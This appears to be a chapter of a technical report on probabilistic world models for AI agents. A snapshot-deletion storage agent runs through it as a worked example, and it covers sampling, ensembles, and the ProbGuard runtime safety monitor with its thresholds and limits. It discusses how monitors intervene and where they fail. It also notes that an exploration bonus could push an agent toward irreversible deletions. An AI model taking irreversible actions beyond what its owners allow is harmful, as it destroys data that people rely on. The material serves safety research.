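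The same causal design performed worst when it used latent variables. It applied an action on variable 3 to latent variable 3, but nothing in training had linked the two. In the smaller systems, its one-step prediction error was close to the other models', so a one-step test would not have revealed the problem.

Madapathi has withdrawn an earlier version's claim of a 36-fold reduction in safety violations. The model behind that claim had learned a network with no causal links. The test hadn't exposed this because its actions set the safety variable directly, so a model could pass without predicting any indirect effects. A useful safety test needs to include harms that actions cause indirectly. The competing Transformer had failed mainly because the dangerous values lay outside its training range. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6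 to 2.0 percent.

The new results come from small artificial systems with the same mathematical form as the winning model and do not involve a language model. The planner also uses a single forecast for each action, without probabilities.

### Other actors

In Madapathi's systems, only the agent acts. Ni and colleagues study what they call event worlds, in which several actors make decisions, things change even while the agent waits, and the agent knows only what a log records. To predict the result of its own action there, a model has to add up the possibilities for everyone else:

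p(outcome | log, own action) = Σ p(others' actions | log, own action) × p(outcome | log, all actions)

The sum covers everything the other actors might do. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a colleague who is also short of space removes the backup before staff can restore a failed job from it. The probability of permanent loss from deleting now then rises from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.024, and the expected value falls from −12.6 to −16.5.

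Ni and colleagues measured how well language models account for other actors, using records of human games of Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at the same time. Once everyone's orders are known, the rules fully determine the next board, so the researchers could test knowledge of the rules separately from the ability to anticipate other players by giving a model either all the orders or only the agent's own.

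Qwen3-8B, a small open model trained further on game records, predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1 percent of the time when given every player's orders and 20.8 percent when given only the agent's. GPT-6-Sol, a much newer commercial model used without further training, scored 40.5 percent and 7.5 percent under the same two conditions. In phases when units move and fight, Qwen3-8B scored 1.8 percent without the other players' orders, about the same as the 1.9 percent from applying the agent's orders and assuming that everyone else stood still. Longer histories and larger models helped little.

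The loss was smaller on Polymarket, a betting market, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy in predicting the direction of price changes fell from 65.5 to 60.2 percent. Many of the test cases came after the agent had placed a large order, which could move the price by itself. How much effort to put into simulating the other actors therefore depends on how much they influence the outcome.

To test how this affects planning, the researchers had an agent play ten phases inside the language model from 500 starting positions. They then replayed the agent's orders in the real game engine, where the opponents responded to the real board. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centers (the territories that players compete for) as it had at the start. With Qwen3-8B and only the agent's own orders, 82.8 percent of the plans succeeded inside the model and 42.2 percent succeeded in the engine.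 An agent that planned directly in the engine succeeded 65.0 percent of the time.

The replay is a harsh test because the agent has to follow its old orders even after the real game has diverged from the simulation. But the same rule applied when the model received everyone's orders, and the success rates were then close, at 55.6 percent in the model and 50.6 percent in the engine. Most of the overestimate therefore came from the model's predictions about the opponents.

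The researchers also let the agent choose among up to ten sets of orders by simulating each one. When the model was given the opponents' orders, more candidates led to better results, and a version of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with more training nearly matched the real engine. Without those orders, the agent gained almost nothing from the extra candidates, although the predicted gain kept rising. This is another example of the optimizer's curse. Knowing the opponents' orders in advance removed it here, but no real agent has that information.

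Comparisons between actions become even less reliable if the model predicts different moves by the other actors for each action. In cases where changing the agent's orders made no difference to the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 29.4 percent when it was given the other players' orders. A simulator could reduce this error by sampling one set of actions for the other actors and using it for every candidate action. This only works if the others can't react to the agent's choice before they act, which is true within a phase of Diplomacy but not for a colleague who gets an alert about a deletion.

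Ni and colleagues recommend planning with a distribution over the other actors' actions instead of a single prediction. Social world models, which predict what people will do or believe, could supply part of that distribution. Ni and colleagues' planning tests used computer opponents that always made the same move in the same position, and people are less predictable.

### The snapshot simulation, specified

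The storage agent can't see whether somebody still needs the snapshots or whether another copy exists. There is a 10 percent chance that somebody needs them, and in one in five of those cases no other copy exists. This gives the probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for deleting now. These probabilities and the dates below are invented.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Actions | A: delete the snapshots on March 10. B: move them to cold storage on March 10 and delete them on April 9. Reference: leave them where they are. |
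| Visible state | Snapshot names, sizes and dates; free space; the job schedule |
| Hidden state | Whether a job or person needs the snapshots; whether every record has another copy |
| What the action sets | A: the snapshots no longer exist. B: their location and reading speed change. |
| Horizon | Until April 10, which includes the month-end and quarter-end jobs on March 31 and the final deletion under B |
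| Continuation policy | The agent deletes nothing else. Under B, it cancels the final deletion if anyone has tried to read the snapshots. |
| Other actors | Scheduled jobs run on their usual dates. Staff notice failed jobs and restore the data if a copy exists. A lock stops colleagues and other clean-up programs from deleting the remaining copies. |
| Recoverable loss | A job fails, but staff can restore everything it needs |
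| Irreversible loss | At least one needed record has no readable copy left anywhere |
| Evidence for the probabilities | Past deletions, with a note of what the administrators knew when they chose to delete |

An annual audit could fall outside this horizon. Before relying on the simulation, the agent would have to ask the owner whether any such audit uses the snapshots.

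## Generating different outcomes from one model

The simulator for the storage agent has to return three outcomes of deleting the snapshots, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. One model can produce outcomes like these in several ways. Developers can run a language model many times, build random variables into a recurrent network, or train a network that turns random noise into possible futures. They can also reduce the situation to a few states and calculate the probability of harm over every path. A system from October 2026 writes all the outcomes, with their probabilities, in a single answer.

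### Sampling a language model repeatedly

A language world model is a language model that predicts what an environment would return after an action. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines its prediction as a random draw:

ô ~ p(· | d, h, a)

Here d is a description of the environment, h is the history of observations and actions so far, a is the new action and ô is the predicted observation. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) makes such predictions in seven domains. Its outputs include tool responses, phone screens and the error message from a script that runs out of memory.

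To generate several possible outcomes, a developer runs the model many times on the same prompt with random sampling switched on. Each run continues to the horizon, and the developer then counts how many runs end in each outcome. If 2 runs out of 100 end with the only copy gone, the estimated probability of that outcome is 2 percent. The runs must continue until the outcomes can be told apart. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* points out that deleting a file can change the state without producing any informative output, so all three outcomes of the deletion may look identical at first.

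The computation required grows in proportion to the number of runs. It grows much faster if the simulator follows every branch at every step, since three outcomes per step give 243 trajectories after five steps. Li and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between shallow simulations, which need little computation but can miss later consequences, and deep searches, which cover many more futures but need more computation.

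The typical failure is mode collapse, in which a generator returns only one or a few of many possible outcomes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested mainly GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. A storage simulator with this fault could return "nothing depended on them" in all of 100 runs, and the agent would conclude that the deletion was safe.

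A higher temperature, the setting that makes sampling more random, doesn't solve this. Temperature divides the gap between the scores that the model gives to two answers. For some targets this gap was about 14, so a 70/30 split would need a temperature of

14 / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 16.5

while the provider allowed at most 2.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured this with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. In the OLMo-2 family of models, the distance between the requested and the sampled distribution was 0.24 before this training and 0.44 after its last stage. The raw models that Jang and colleagues tested also missed several targets, so sampling from a raw model may reduce the problem but does not eliminate it.

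A remedy that takes less computation is to ask the model for the distribution itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called verbalized sampling, in which the model lists several responses with a probability for each, and ordinary software then draws from the list. In tests by Jang and colleagues where the prompt already contained the correct distribution, asking for the probabilities in one call gave an average distance of 0.03, compared with 0.52 for repeated sampling. When the model had to predict how Americans answered survey questions, the distance was 0.22 if it described the distribution in one call and 0.46 if it played different respondents in repeated calls. The 0.22 is the better guide for a world model, because nobody can put the right probabilities in its prompt.

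An agent may receive only one predicted outcome for each action, even when the model considers several. In a customer service example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the model reasons about several plausible customer replies, then outputs one likely next state. The method in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) samples several candidate actions but estimates the value of each from one predicted observation.

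Further training can make a model sample more accurately. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, worked with a small Qwen2.5 model that gave "heads" a probability of 67.8 percent for a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average scores. An answer's score is

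2 × (target probability of this answer − its frequency among the other answers)

If 40 of the other 63 answers are heads, another answer of heads scores 2 × (0.005 − 0.635) = −1.26, so training makes heads less likely. After training, the model's probability of answering heads was 4.1 percent, which was much better but still about eight times the 0.5 percent target.

Rare outcomes are hard to train because an outcome that appears just once in 63 answers already has a frequency of 1.6 percent. If the score recorded only whether an outcome was too common or too rare, training could not distinguish a target of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. Arabi and colleagues therefore make the score depend on how far the frequency is from the target. Their method also needs the target probabilities in advance, so developers of a world model would first have to estimate them from repeated runs.

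### Random variables and noise inside the model

World models that learn from camera images or sensor readings usually have a source of randomness inside the network, as the one by Ha and Schmidhuber did. A common later design is the recurrent state-space model, which the planning system PlaNet introduced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each of its steps with these equations:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

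z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t)

o_t ~ p(o_t | h_t, z_t)

The model computes the memory h_t deterministically from the previous step. It then samples the latent variable z_t from a distribution that depends on h_t, and uses both to predict the observation o_t. For a rollout, the program updates the memory with the next action, samples a new z_t, and repeats these steps up to the horizon. Running the rollout again can give a different trajectory because the sampled values of z_t differ.

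The memory keeps each trajectory consistent with its earlier draws. Suppose a draw in the first week settles whether anybody needs the snapshots, with a 10 percent chance that somebody does. The memory can carry the result forward to the month-end job. A model without memory might redraw it every week, and somebody would then need the snapshots in 34 percent of four-week rollouts (1 − 0.9⁴).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that z_t can follow a normal distribution or consist of categories. Categories seem more natural for either-or facts, such as whether a second copy exists. During training, another network also receives the real observation and infers which z_t fits it. A simulation has no real observation yet, so the model has to draw z_t from its memory alone.

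Once such a model is trained, its rollouts take little compute because it can work with compressed states without generating every image. But it needs many recorded transitions from its own environment, and a company with a few hundred past deletions doesn't have enough.

The typical failure of these models is posterior collapse, in which the network learns to ignore z_t and always predicts the same future. Developers can detect this by comparing rollouts that draw z_t at random with rollouts that keep it at its average. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) reports that its model produced one coherent movement when z_t was fixed, and different but anatomically possible movements when z_t was drawn at random. The paper also tracks how much the real observation changes the distribution of z_t during training, and takes a persistent change as confirmation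 that z_t captures irreducible uncertainty. But a persistent change shows only that the network uses z_t, not that the resulting probabilities are correct.

Flow matching, which Porcher and colleagues used for their bouncing objects, starts each future from random noise. In training, the program mixes a real future x₁ with noise x₀,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

for some t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from the mixture and the known past. To simulate, it starts with fresh noise and takes many small steps in the predicted directions. Diffusion models are similar, except that they learn to remove noise gradually. Every future takes several passes through the network, and the user still has to count samples to estimate a probability. A rare future can easily be absent from a small set of samples.

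### Calculating the probability over all paths

If a situation has only a few states that matter, a program can add up the probabilities of all paths without sampling any. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that does this for AI agents. It uses a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others.

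A domain expert defines the states through yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than a set limit. Three questions give at most eight states, and the expert rules out impossible states and transitions. ProbGuard then counts the transitions in recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of these cases, a probability of 16.85 percent. To avoid treating a transition as impossible merely because nobody has recorded it, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every allowed transition:

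p(next state j | state i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

where n_ij is the number of recorded moves from i to j, n_i is the number of moves out of i, and k_i is the number of moves that the expert allows from i.

The snapshot deletion can serve as a three-state example. In the state "open", the snapshots are gone and some jobs that may need them haven't run yet. In "settled", every record that anyone needed has turned up elsewhere. In "lost", a needed record has no copy. The last two states are final. Suppose that an open case stays open for another week with probability 0.50, becomes settled with probability 0.49 and becomes lost with probability 0.01. If x is the probability that an open case ever ends in a loss, then

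x = 0.01 + 0.50x

and so x = 0.02. The same result comes from adding the loss in the first week, the second week and so on: 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02. A simulation that stopped after one week would find only half of the risk.

ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe, here 0.98, falls below a threshold θ that the user sets. With θ = 0.9, it would allow the deletion despite the expected value of −12.6, because the threshold does not depend on how bad the harm is. With θ = 0.999, which matches the owner's limit of one permanent loss in a thousand, it would intervene. ProbGuard would also have to run this check before the deletion, since an alarm in the open state comes too late. One solution is to add a yes-or-no question about whether the agent is proposing a deletion.

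The added counts strongly affect the estimate when data is scarce. Suppose the company has records of 30 deletions, all settled. Adding one to each count gives 31 moves to "settled" and 1 to "lost", so the estimated probability of loss is 1/32, or 3.1 percent. Weeks in which a case stays open delay the result but don't change this probability. With these records, the estimate would be the same whether the true risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. It would fall to one in a thousand only after 998 deletions without a loss.

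A Markov chain also assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If the month-end job runs without trouble, the risk should fall, but the chain still gives a 2 percent risk for any open case unless one of its questions covers that job. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that omitting such facts from the state description can bias the estimates. The recorded runs also reflect the agent's usual behaviour, which acts as the continuation policy, so developers need new runs if they change the agent.

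Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They learned the chain from 30 recorded runs per task. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt that included the safety rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
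| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the useful work. Warnings preserved 80 percent of the completed tasks and removed about 65 percent of the unsafe runs. But warnings leave the decision to the agent, so they are a weak safeguard against irreversible actions.

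The monitor also gave early warnings in seven scenarios with the Apollo driving system, which combines neural networks and hand-written rules but contains no language model. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, though in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive. Thirty runs per scenario is fewer than the 185 to 1,016 that the paper's formal analysis requires.

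Once the chain is known, ProbGuard can compute the probability for every state in advance and then look it up. This took less than 50 milliseconds per decision for household chains of up to 32 states.

### A model that writes out the distribution

Conversations and negotiations have too many possible states for a small chain. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 4 billion parameters trained for these cases, called a Distributional Social World Model (DSWM). Its input is what the agent has seen of the conversation so far and one action the agent might take. In a single output, it lists several possible responses from the other participants. Each response has a probability and predicted outcomes, such as revenue or trust, for immediately after the response and for the end of the conversation. An additional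 entry can cover all remaining responses.

Suppose a seller can ask for 90 dollars, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.6, or for 80 dollars, which the buyer accepts with probability 0.9. If the buyer refuses, the seller gets nothing. The expected revenues are

90 dollars: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54

80 dollars: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72

Acceptance is the most likely response to both offers. An agent whose model predicted only that response would therefore choose the 90-dollar offer, even though the 80-dollar offer is better on average across the full distribution of responses.

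### Training on 50 continuations

Pham and colleagues produced their training data by simulation, as follows:

1. They saved the complete state of a conversation between language models, including the participants' private goals.
2. They carried out the same action from this state 50 times and sampled the other participants' responses. For many of the saved states, they continued all 50 conversations to the end.
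3. They calculated outcomes such as revenue directly, and had a language model grade the others.
4. They separated the responses by what they did, such as accepting or making a counteroffer, then grouped those with similar wording.
5. They set the probability of each group to its share of the 50 responses, and its outcomes to the averages within the group.

If 45 of 50 buyers accept, the acceptance group gets a probability of 45/50 = 0.90. Grouping doesn't change the expected value, because weighting the group averages by group size gives the average of all 50 runs.

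All 50 runs share the same private goals, so they differ only because the responses are random. DSWM doesn't receive the private goals and has to learn from many different conversations how they vary. This matters for the storage agent because its uncertainty is almost entirely about hidden facts. If developers repeated a deletion 50 times from one saved state, all 50 runs would end the same way, because the saved state determines whether a second copy exists. They would need 50 past cases that looked alike to the agent but had different hidden facts.

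Suppose 45 of these cases were harmless, 4 led to a job that staff could repair and 1 destroyed the only copy. These shares match the original table, so the average value is again −12.6. But every deletion returns the same success message, so if the developers grouped the cases by the immediate response, as DSWM does, all 50 could fall into one group. The model would learn a single outcome with probability 1 and a value of −12.6. The average would be right, but the agent could no longer tell that it came from a rare and permanent loss. For such actions, developers would have to group the cases by how they end.

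In supervised training, DSWM learned to reproduce these lists from 12,247 examples. This method penalises a good prediction that words or groups the responses differently from the example, so Pham and colleagues continued with GRPO. The reward for an output is

R = g × (0.35D + 0.20C + 0.10P + 0.30S + 0.05V)

D is 1 minus the total variation distance between the predicted probabilities and the frequencies in the 50 runs. If 45 buyers accept and 5 leave, but the model predicts 0.80 and 0.20, the distance is 0.10 and D is 0.90. C is the share of the 50 responses that match a predicted response, and P is the share of the predicted probability assigned to responses that occurred at least once. S measures the accuracy of the predicted outcomes, and V penalises near-duplicate responses. The factor g is zero if the output is unreadable or incomplete.

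Each output contains a whole distribution, so GRPO can score it directly against the 50 runs, whereas Arabi and colleagues had to judge individual draws. But the reward gives little weight to rare events. If a prediction omits a response that occurs 2 percent of the time and moves its probability to the others, it loses about 0.011 through D and C, no matter how serious the consequences of that response would be.

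### From predictions to a choice

At each turn, the agent's language model proposes up to four actions, and DSWM makes one prediction for each. The program calculates the expected outcomes, then removes any action whose expected harm, for instance in privacy violations, exceeds the lowest among the candidates by more than a small margin. Next, it removes any action that is worse than another on at least one measure and better on none. The language model chooses among the remaining actions after receiving the expected outcomes, a combined score for each action, and the two most likely responses to each action with their probabilities.

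The separate responses also matter when the goal combines several measures nonlinearly. In one task, agents should share the right facts and ask for the right ones. If all else is perfect, the score is the fourth root of the product of these two measures. Pham and colleagues give an invented example in which action A leads with equal probability to (1.0, 0.2) or (0.2, 1.0), and action B to (0.8, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.8). Both actions average (0.6, 0.6), so scoring the averages would give each action 0.775. If the program instead scores each outcome and then averages the scores, A gets 0.669 and B gets 0.752, so B is better.

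### Results against simpler predictors

Pham and colleagues tested the system in five simulated environments. It had trained on negotiation, role-play and scenes from film and television scripts, while mediation and information sharing in groups were new to it. Three language models that had produced none of the training data, including Claude Sonnet 5, took part in the test conversations. The comparison included a model that predicts a single future, one that predicts only the expected outcomes, and one that generates 30 separate futures and averages them.

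| Method | Customer's gain in negotiation | Change in consensus in mediation | Information-sharing score | Tokens per action in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice without predictions | 195.46 | 0.0616 | 0.1789 | none |
| Single future | 206.05 | 0.0452 | 0.1795 | 438 |
| Direct expectation | 208.68 | 0.0440 | 0.1840 | 112 |
| 30 sampled futures | 255.56 | 0.0569 | 0.2160 | 13,140 |
| DSWM, supervised training only | 261.28 | 0.0613 | 0.2173 | 760 |
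| DSWM, full training | 272.82 | 0.0628 | 0.2508 | 812 |

The fully trained DSWM had the best average on 13 of 15 measures. In the role-play environment, SOTOPIA, it used 16.2 times fewer tokens than sampling 30 futures and was 4.8 times faster. The simpler predictors were trained without reinforcement learning, so a fair comparison uses the version of DSWM with supervised training only. This version still did better than sampling 30 futures on all 15 measures, but sometimes only slightly (0.2173 against 0.2160 in one case). DSWM's clearest advantages over sampling are therefore its lower token use and greater speed.

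In negotiation, DSWM with supervised training alone predicted the expected value of each action more accurately than direct expectation, the model trained specifically to predict it, with a typical error of 0.139 compared with 0.171. Learning the separate outcomes seems to have helped DSWM get the average right, so it may be useful even for a risk-neutral agent, which needs only one expected value per action. In role-play the two errors were almost equal, at 0.133 and 0.134, and direct expectation required by far the least computation of any method.

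Predictions did not help on every measure. In mediation, an agent that chose among its own proposals without predictions raised consensus almost as much as the full system did, and more than an agent using any of the three simpler predictors. But the full system scored 4.33 out of 5 for the mediator's skill, compared with 3.32 without predictions. In the information-sharing task, reinforcement learning improved most scores but raised the rate of critical privacy violations from 22.8 to 24.5 percent, an increase about as large as the usual variation between training runs. An agent acting alone had a rate of 34.9 percent.

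### Which parts of the forecast mattered

Pham and colleagues altered the trained model's predictions to find out which parts of the output were useful. The customer's gain in negotiation fell from 272.82 to 243.85 when they kept only the most likely response, and to 254.60 when they kept all the responses but gave them equal probabilities. In role-play, keeping only the most likely response lowered the score from 8.21 to 7.87 on a ten-point scale, while equal probabilities made little difference (8.16).

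Shuffling the probabilities among the responses lowered the gain in negotiation to 209.53, well below the result with equal probabilities. In this environment, misleading probabilities therefore did more harm than uninformative ones.

The descriptions of the responses also helped the agent in the scenes from scripts, where the share of goals achieved fell from 0.72 to 0.60 when the agent received only the expected outcomes. In negotiation the descriptions had no effect, because money was the only measure and the second filter had already removed every action except the most profitable. Training on a wider range of outcomes improved performance in the new environments. With 25 kinds of outcome instead of 5, the information-sharing score rose from 0.1851 to 0.2508.

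### Limits for safety decisions

All the other participants in these tests were language models, and Pham and colleagues did not test whether the predictions carry over to people. A language model also graded most of the outcomes, and its grades correlated only moderately (0.68 to 0.76) with one researcher's grades. The predicted final outcomes assume that the agent continues without DSWM, but the agent consults DSWM again at every turn. The researchers didn't test calibration, so it is unknown whether responses given a 10 percent probability occur 10 percent of the time.

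With 50 runs per action, the training probabilities come in steps of 0.02. An event with a true probability of 2 percent is absent from 36 percent of batches of 50 (0.98⁵⁰). If the storage agent's batch contained no permanent loss, the estimated value of deleting now would typically be about 7.6, compared with 4.9 for archiving first, and the agent would delete. The steps are also too coarse for the owner's limit of one loss in a thousand. A risk of exactly that size would appear as zero in 95 percent of batches and as at least 2 percent in the rest.

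Pham and colleagues state that the filters are not safety mechanisms, and their design shows why. The filters use expected costs, so a very small chance of a disaster can look the same as a larger chance of a minor problem. They also compare the proposals only with one another, so if all four are dangerous, the least dangerous one remains available. If every prediction is unreadable, the program allows all the proposals and lets the agent choose without a forecast, whereas a guardrail for irreversible actions would need to hold them.

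## Using several models to show what the simulator does not know

A simulator can return several outcomes and give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose it puts the chance of permanent loss from deleting the snapshots at 0.001, when the right figure is 0.02. A thousand rollouts would show about one loss, and the chance of seeing five or more is below half a percent. Running more rollouts wouldn't correct the error, because they would all come from the same model. To find out how much the estimate depends on that model, the agent needs to compare it with estimates from other models that fit the records about equally well.

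### From resampled records to scored actions

An ensemble supplies such models. A well-known early example is PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built to control simulated robots. It works as follows:

1. Resample: for each of five neural networks, PETS draws a new training set at random from all recorded steps. It puts each record back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all.
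2. Train: each network learns to return a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents outcome randomness.
3. Assign: PETS makes 20 copies of the present state, called particles, and assigns each to one of the networks.
4. Roll forward: for a candidate sequence of actions, each particle repeatedly draws its next state from a network's distribution, up to the horizon.
5. Score: PETS averages the total reward over the particles. A search procedure then tries new sequences similar to the best ones so far.
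6. Act: the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. After each trial, PETS retrains the networks on the enlarged records.

The resampling leaves out about 37 percent of the records each time, so if a company's records contain one permanent loss, each network has about a 37 percent chance of training without it and a 26 percent chance of training on it more than once. The networks will then give different probabilities of loss, which is appropriate because a single case is weak evidence.

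Networks' predictions also tend to differ where there are no training records. Chua and colleagues trained two networks on noisy points from a curve with a gap in the middle, and their predictions agreed near the points but not far from them. The variance a single network returns can't replace this comparison, because training doesn't constrain it away from the data. Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or grow towards infinity, and had to limit it to the range found in training.

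On four simulated tasks, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of a leading method that uses no world model. The ensemble of probabilistic networks generally did best, followed by a single probabilistic network and then an ensemble of networks that each return one forecast. For these tasks, representing randomness in outcomes seems to have mattered at least as much as having several models.

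PETS only averages over the networks, however, so it is not a safety check. A plan for which all five networks predict a reward of 50 gets the same score as a plan for which four predict 75 and the fifth predicts −50. Twenty particles are also too few to show rare harms reliably.

### Keeping one model or switching at every step

In one version of PETS, each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout. In the other, it gets a randomly chosen network at every step. Suppose one model predicts that the free space on a disk will grow by exactly 1 gigabyte a day, and another predicts that it will shrink by exactly 1 gigabyte a day. If every particle keeps its model, half of them end 30 gigabytes up after 30 days and half end 30 gigabytes down. If the program picks a model at random every day, the ups and downs mostly cancel. The particles then end around the starting level with a standard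 deviation of only 5.5 gigabytes, although neither model predicts this result.

Switching also makes the disk look random from day to day, although both models rule this out. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) criticises switching because the choice of network adds randomness at every step that the real environment doesn't have, and later steps build on the result. In the paper's example of a simple random process, the simulated trajectories soon spread much more widely than the real ones.

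Chua and colleagues found that the method of rolling forward had little effect on performance, so an agent that needs only a good average can probably use either version. To measure how much its models disagree, an agent has to run each one separately. *Model-based deep reinforcement learning for accelerated learning from flow simulations* (2024) mixes models within a trajectory to train a robust controller, then generates one extra trajectory from each model to measure the uncertainty.

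### Splitting the variance

When each trajectory keeps its model, the total variance of a prediction Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = average of Var(Y | model) + variance of E(Y | model)

The first part is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their means. To derive this, let model m predict a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². Its average value of Y² is then σ_m² + μ_m². Averaging over the models and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ gives

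Var(Y) = average of σ_m² + (average of μ_m² − μ̄²)

and the expression in brackets is the variance of the μ_m. For the disk, the variance within each model is 0 and the variance between them is 30² = 900, so all the uncertainty is about which model is right.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) attributes the first part, the variance within models, to outcome randomness and the second, the variance between models, to model uncertainty. With the snapshots, however, all the models may treat the existence of a second copy as unknown. That uncertainty then counts as variance within the models, even though the agent could remove it by searching the backups. A small variance between models therefore doesn't mean that further checks are pointless.

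### Three models of the snapshot deletion

Suppose three models give different probabilities that deleting now will cause a permanent loss, but all give a probability of 0.08 for a recoverable problem. A yes-or-no event with probability p has variance p(1 − p).

| Model | Probability of permanent loss | Variance within the model | Expected value of deleting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | +6.6 |
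| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.0466 | −41.9 |
| Average | 0.020 | 0.0192 | −12.6 |

The variance between the models is

(0.019² + 0.010² + 0.029²) / 3 ≈ 0.00043

and the total is 0.0192 + 0.0004 = 0.0196. Only 2.2 percent of the variance lies between the models, which sounds like near-agreement. Yet the highest probability is 49 times the lowest. Model 1 would have the agent delete the snapshots, since +6.6 beats the 4.9 for archiving first, while models 2 and 3 would have it archive them. Model 1 is also the only one under which deletion stays within the owner's limit of one permanent loss in a thousand.

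The share of the variance that lies between models is small because the event is rare. The variance within a model is roughly the probability of the event, while the variance between models depends on squared differences between small probabilities. If two models gave a loss a probability of zero and the third gave it 0.06, the share would be only 4 percent, the highest possible for three probabilities that average 0.02. The total variance doesn't show this disagreement either, because it would still be 0.0196 if all three models gave a probability of 0.02.

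The 2017 paper also describes a split that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, instead of variance. In this example, the entropy split attributes about 12 percent of the uncertainty to the choice of model, which is a better warning but still a poor description of a 49-fold disagreement. For rare and serious outcomes, the simulator should report each model's probability, or at least the range, as in "0.02 on average, from 0.001 to 0.049".

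The range tends to widen as developers add models, so ranges from ensembles of different sizes aren't comparable. The true probability can also lie outside the range. The range is unreliable if developers run too few rollouts of each model. With 100 rollouts each, model 1 would show no loss 90 percent of the time and model 2 37 percent, so the two would often look the same. Telling them apart takes about a thousand rollouts of each.

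### Disagreement at the edge of a model's knowledge

Developers can also use disagreement between models to find where a simulator stops being reliable. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added this check to DreamerV3, an agent that learns to act by practising inside its own world model. Alongside the world model, they trained five small networks that each predict a compressed version of the next image from the same state and action. The variance of the five predictions is the uncertainty score. If an outcome is random but the networks have seen it often, they all learn the same average and the score falls. A high score therefore points to missing experience rather than chance.

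The agent earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, so it collects data that the model lacks. It also uses the disagreement score to discard unreliable rollouts before learning from them. A simulated state counts as risky if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step of the rollout, and the agent drops any rollout in which at least a quarter of the states are risky. Liu and colleagues compare each state with others at the same step because disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer. Comparing states this way worked better than using a single average for all steps.

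On a highway in the driving simulator CARLA, the agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for the original DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. Each part also improved the reward on its own. But measured crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064, so the higher reward is not evidence of greater safety. The longer distance may account for the rise, since the intensity per metre was about the same (6.1, compared with 6.3 for DreamerV3).

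The filter compares rollouts with one another, so if the networks disagree strongly about all of them, as they may in an unfamiliar environment, none stands out. The exploration bonus is suitable only where mistakes are harmless. For example, it would give a storage agent a reason to delete snapshots simply because the outcome was unknown.

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between networks to make a robot more cautious. Their method combines the networks' predictions into one estimate, giving more weight to networks that return a smaller variance. It measures model uncertainty by how far the individual predictions are from this estimate, and ends a rollout when the uncertainty is too high at one step or has built up too far over several. To make exploration safer, they trained a filter that replaces an action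 if simulation shows it would lead to a failure or into a region where the networks disagree. They report a hundredfold reduction in failures compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures, though the filter comes with no strict guarantee.

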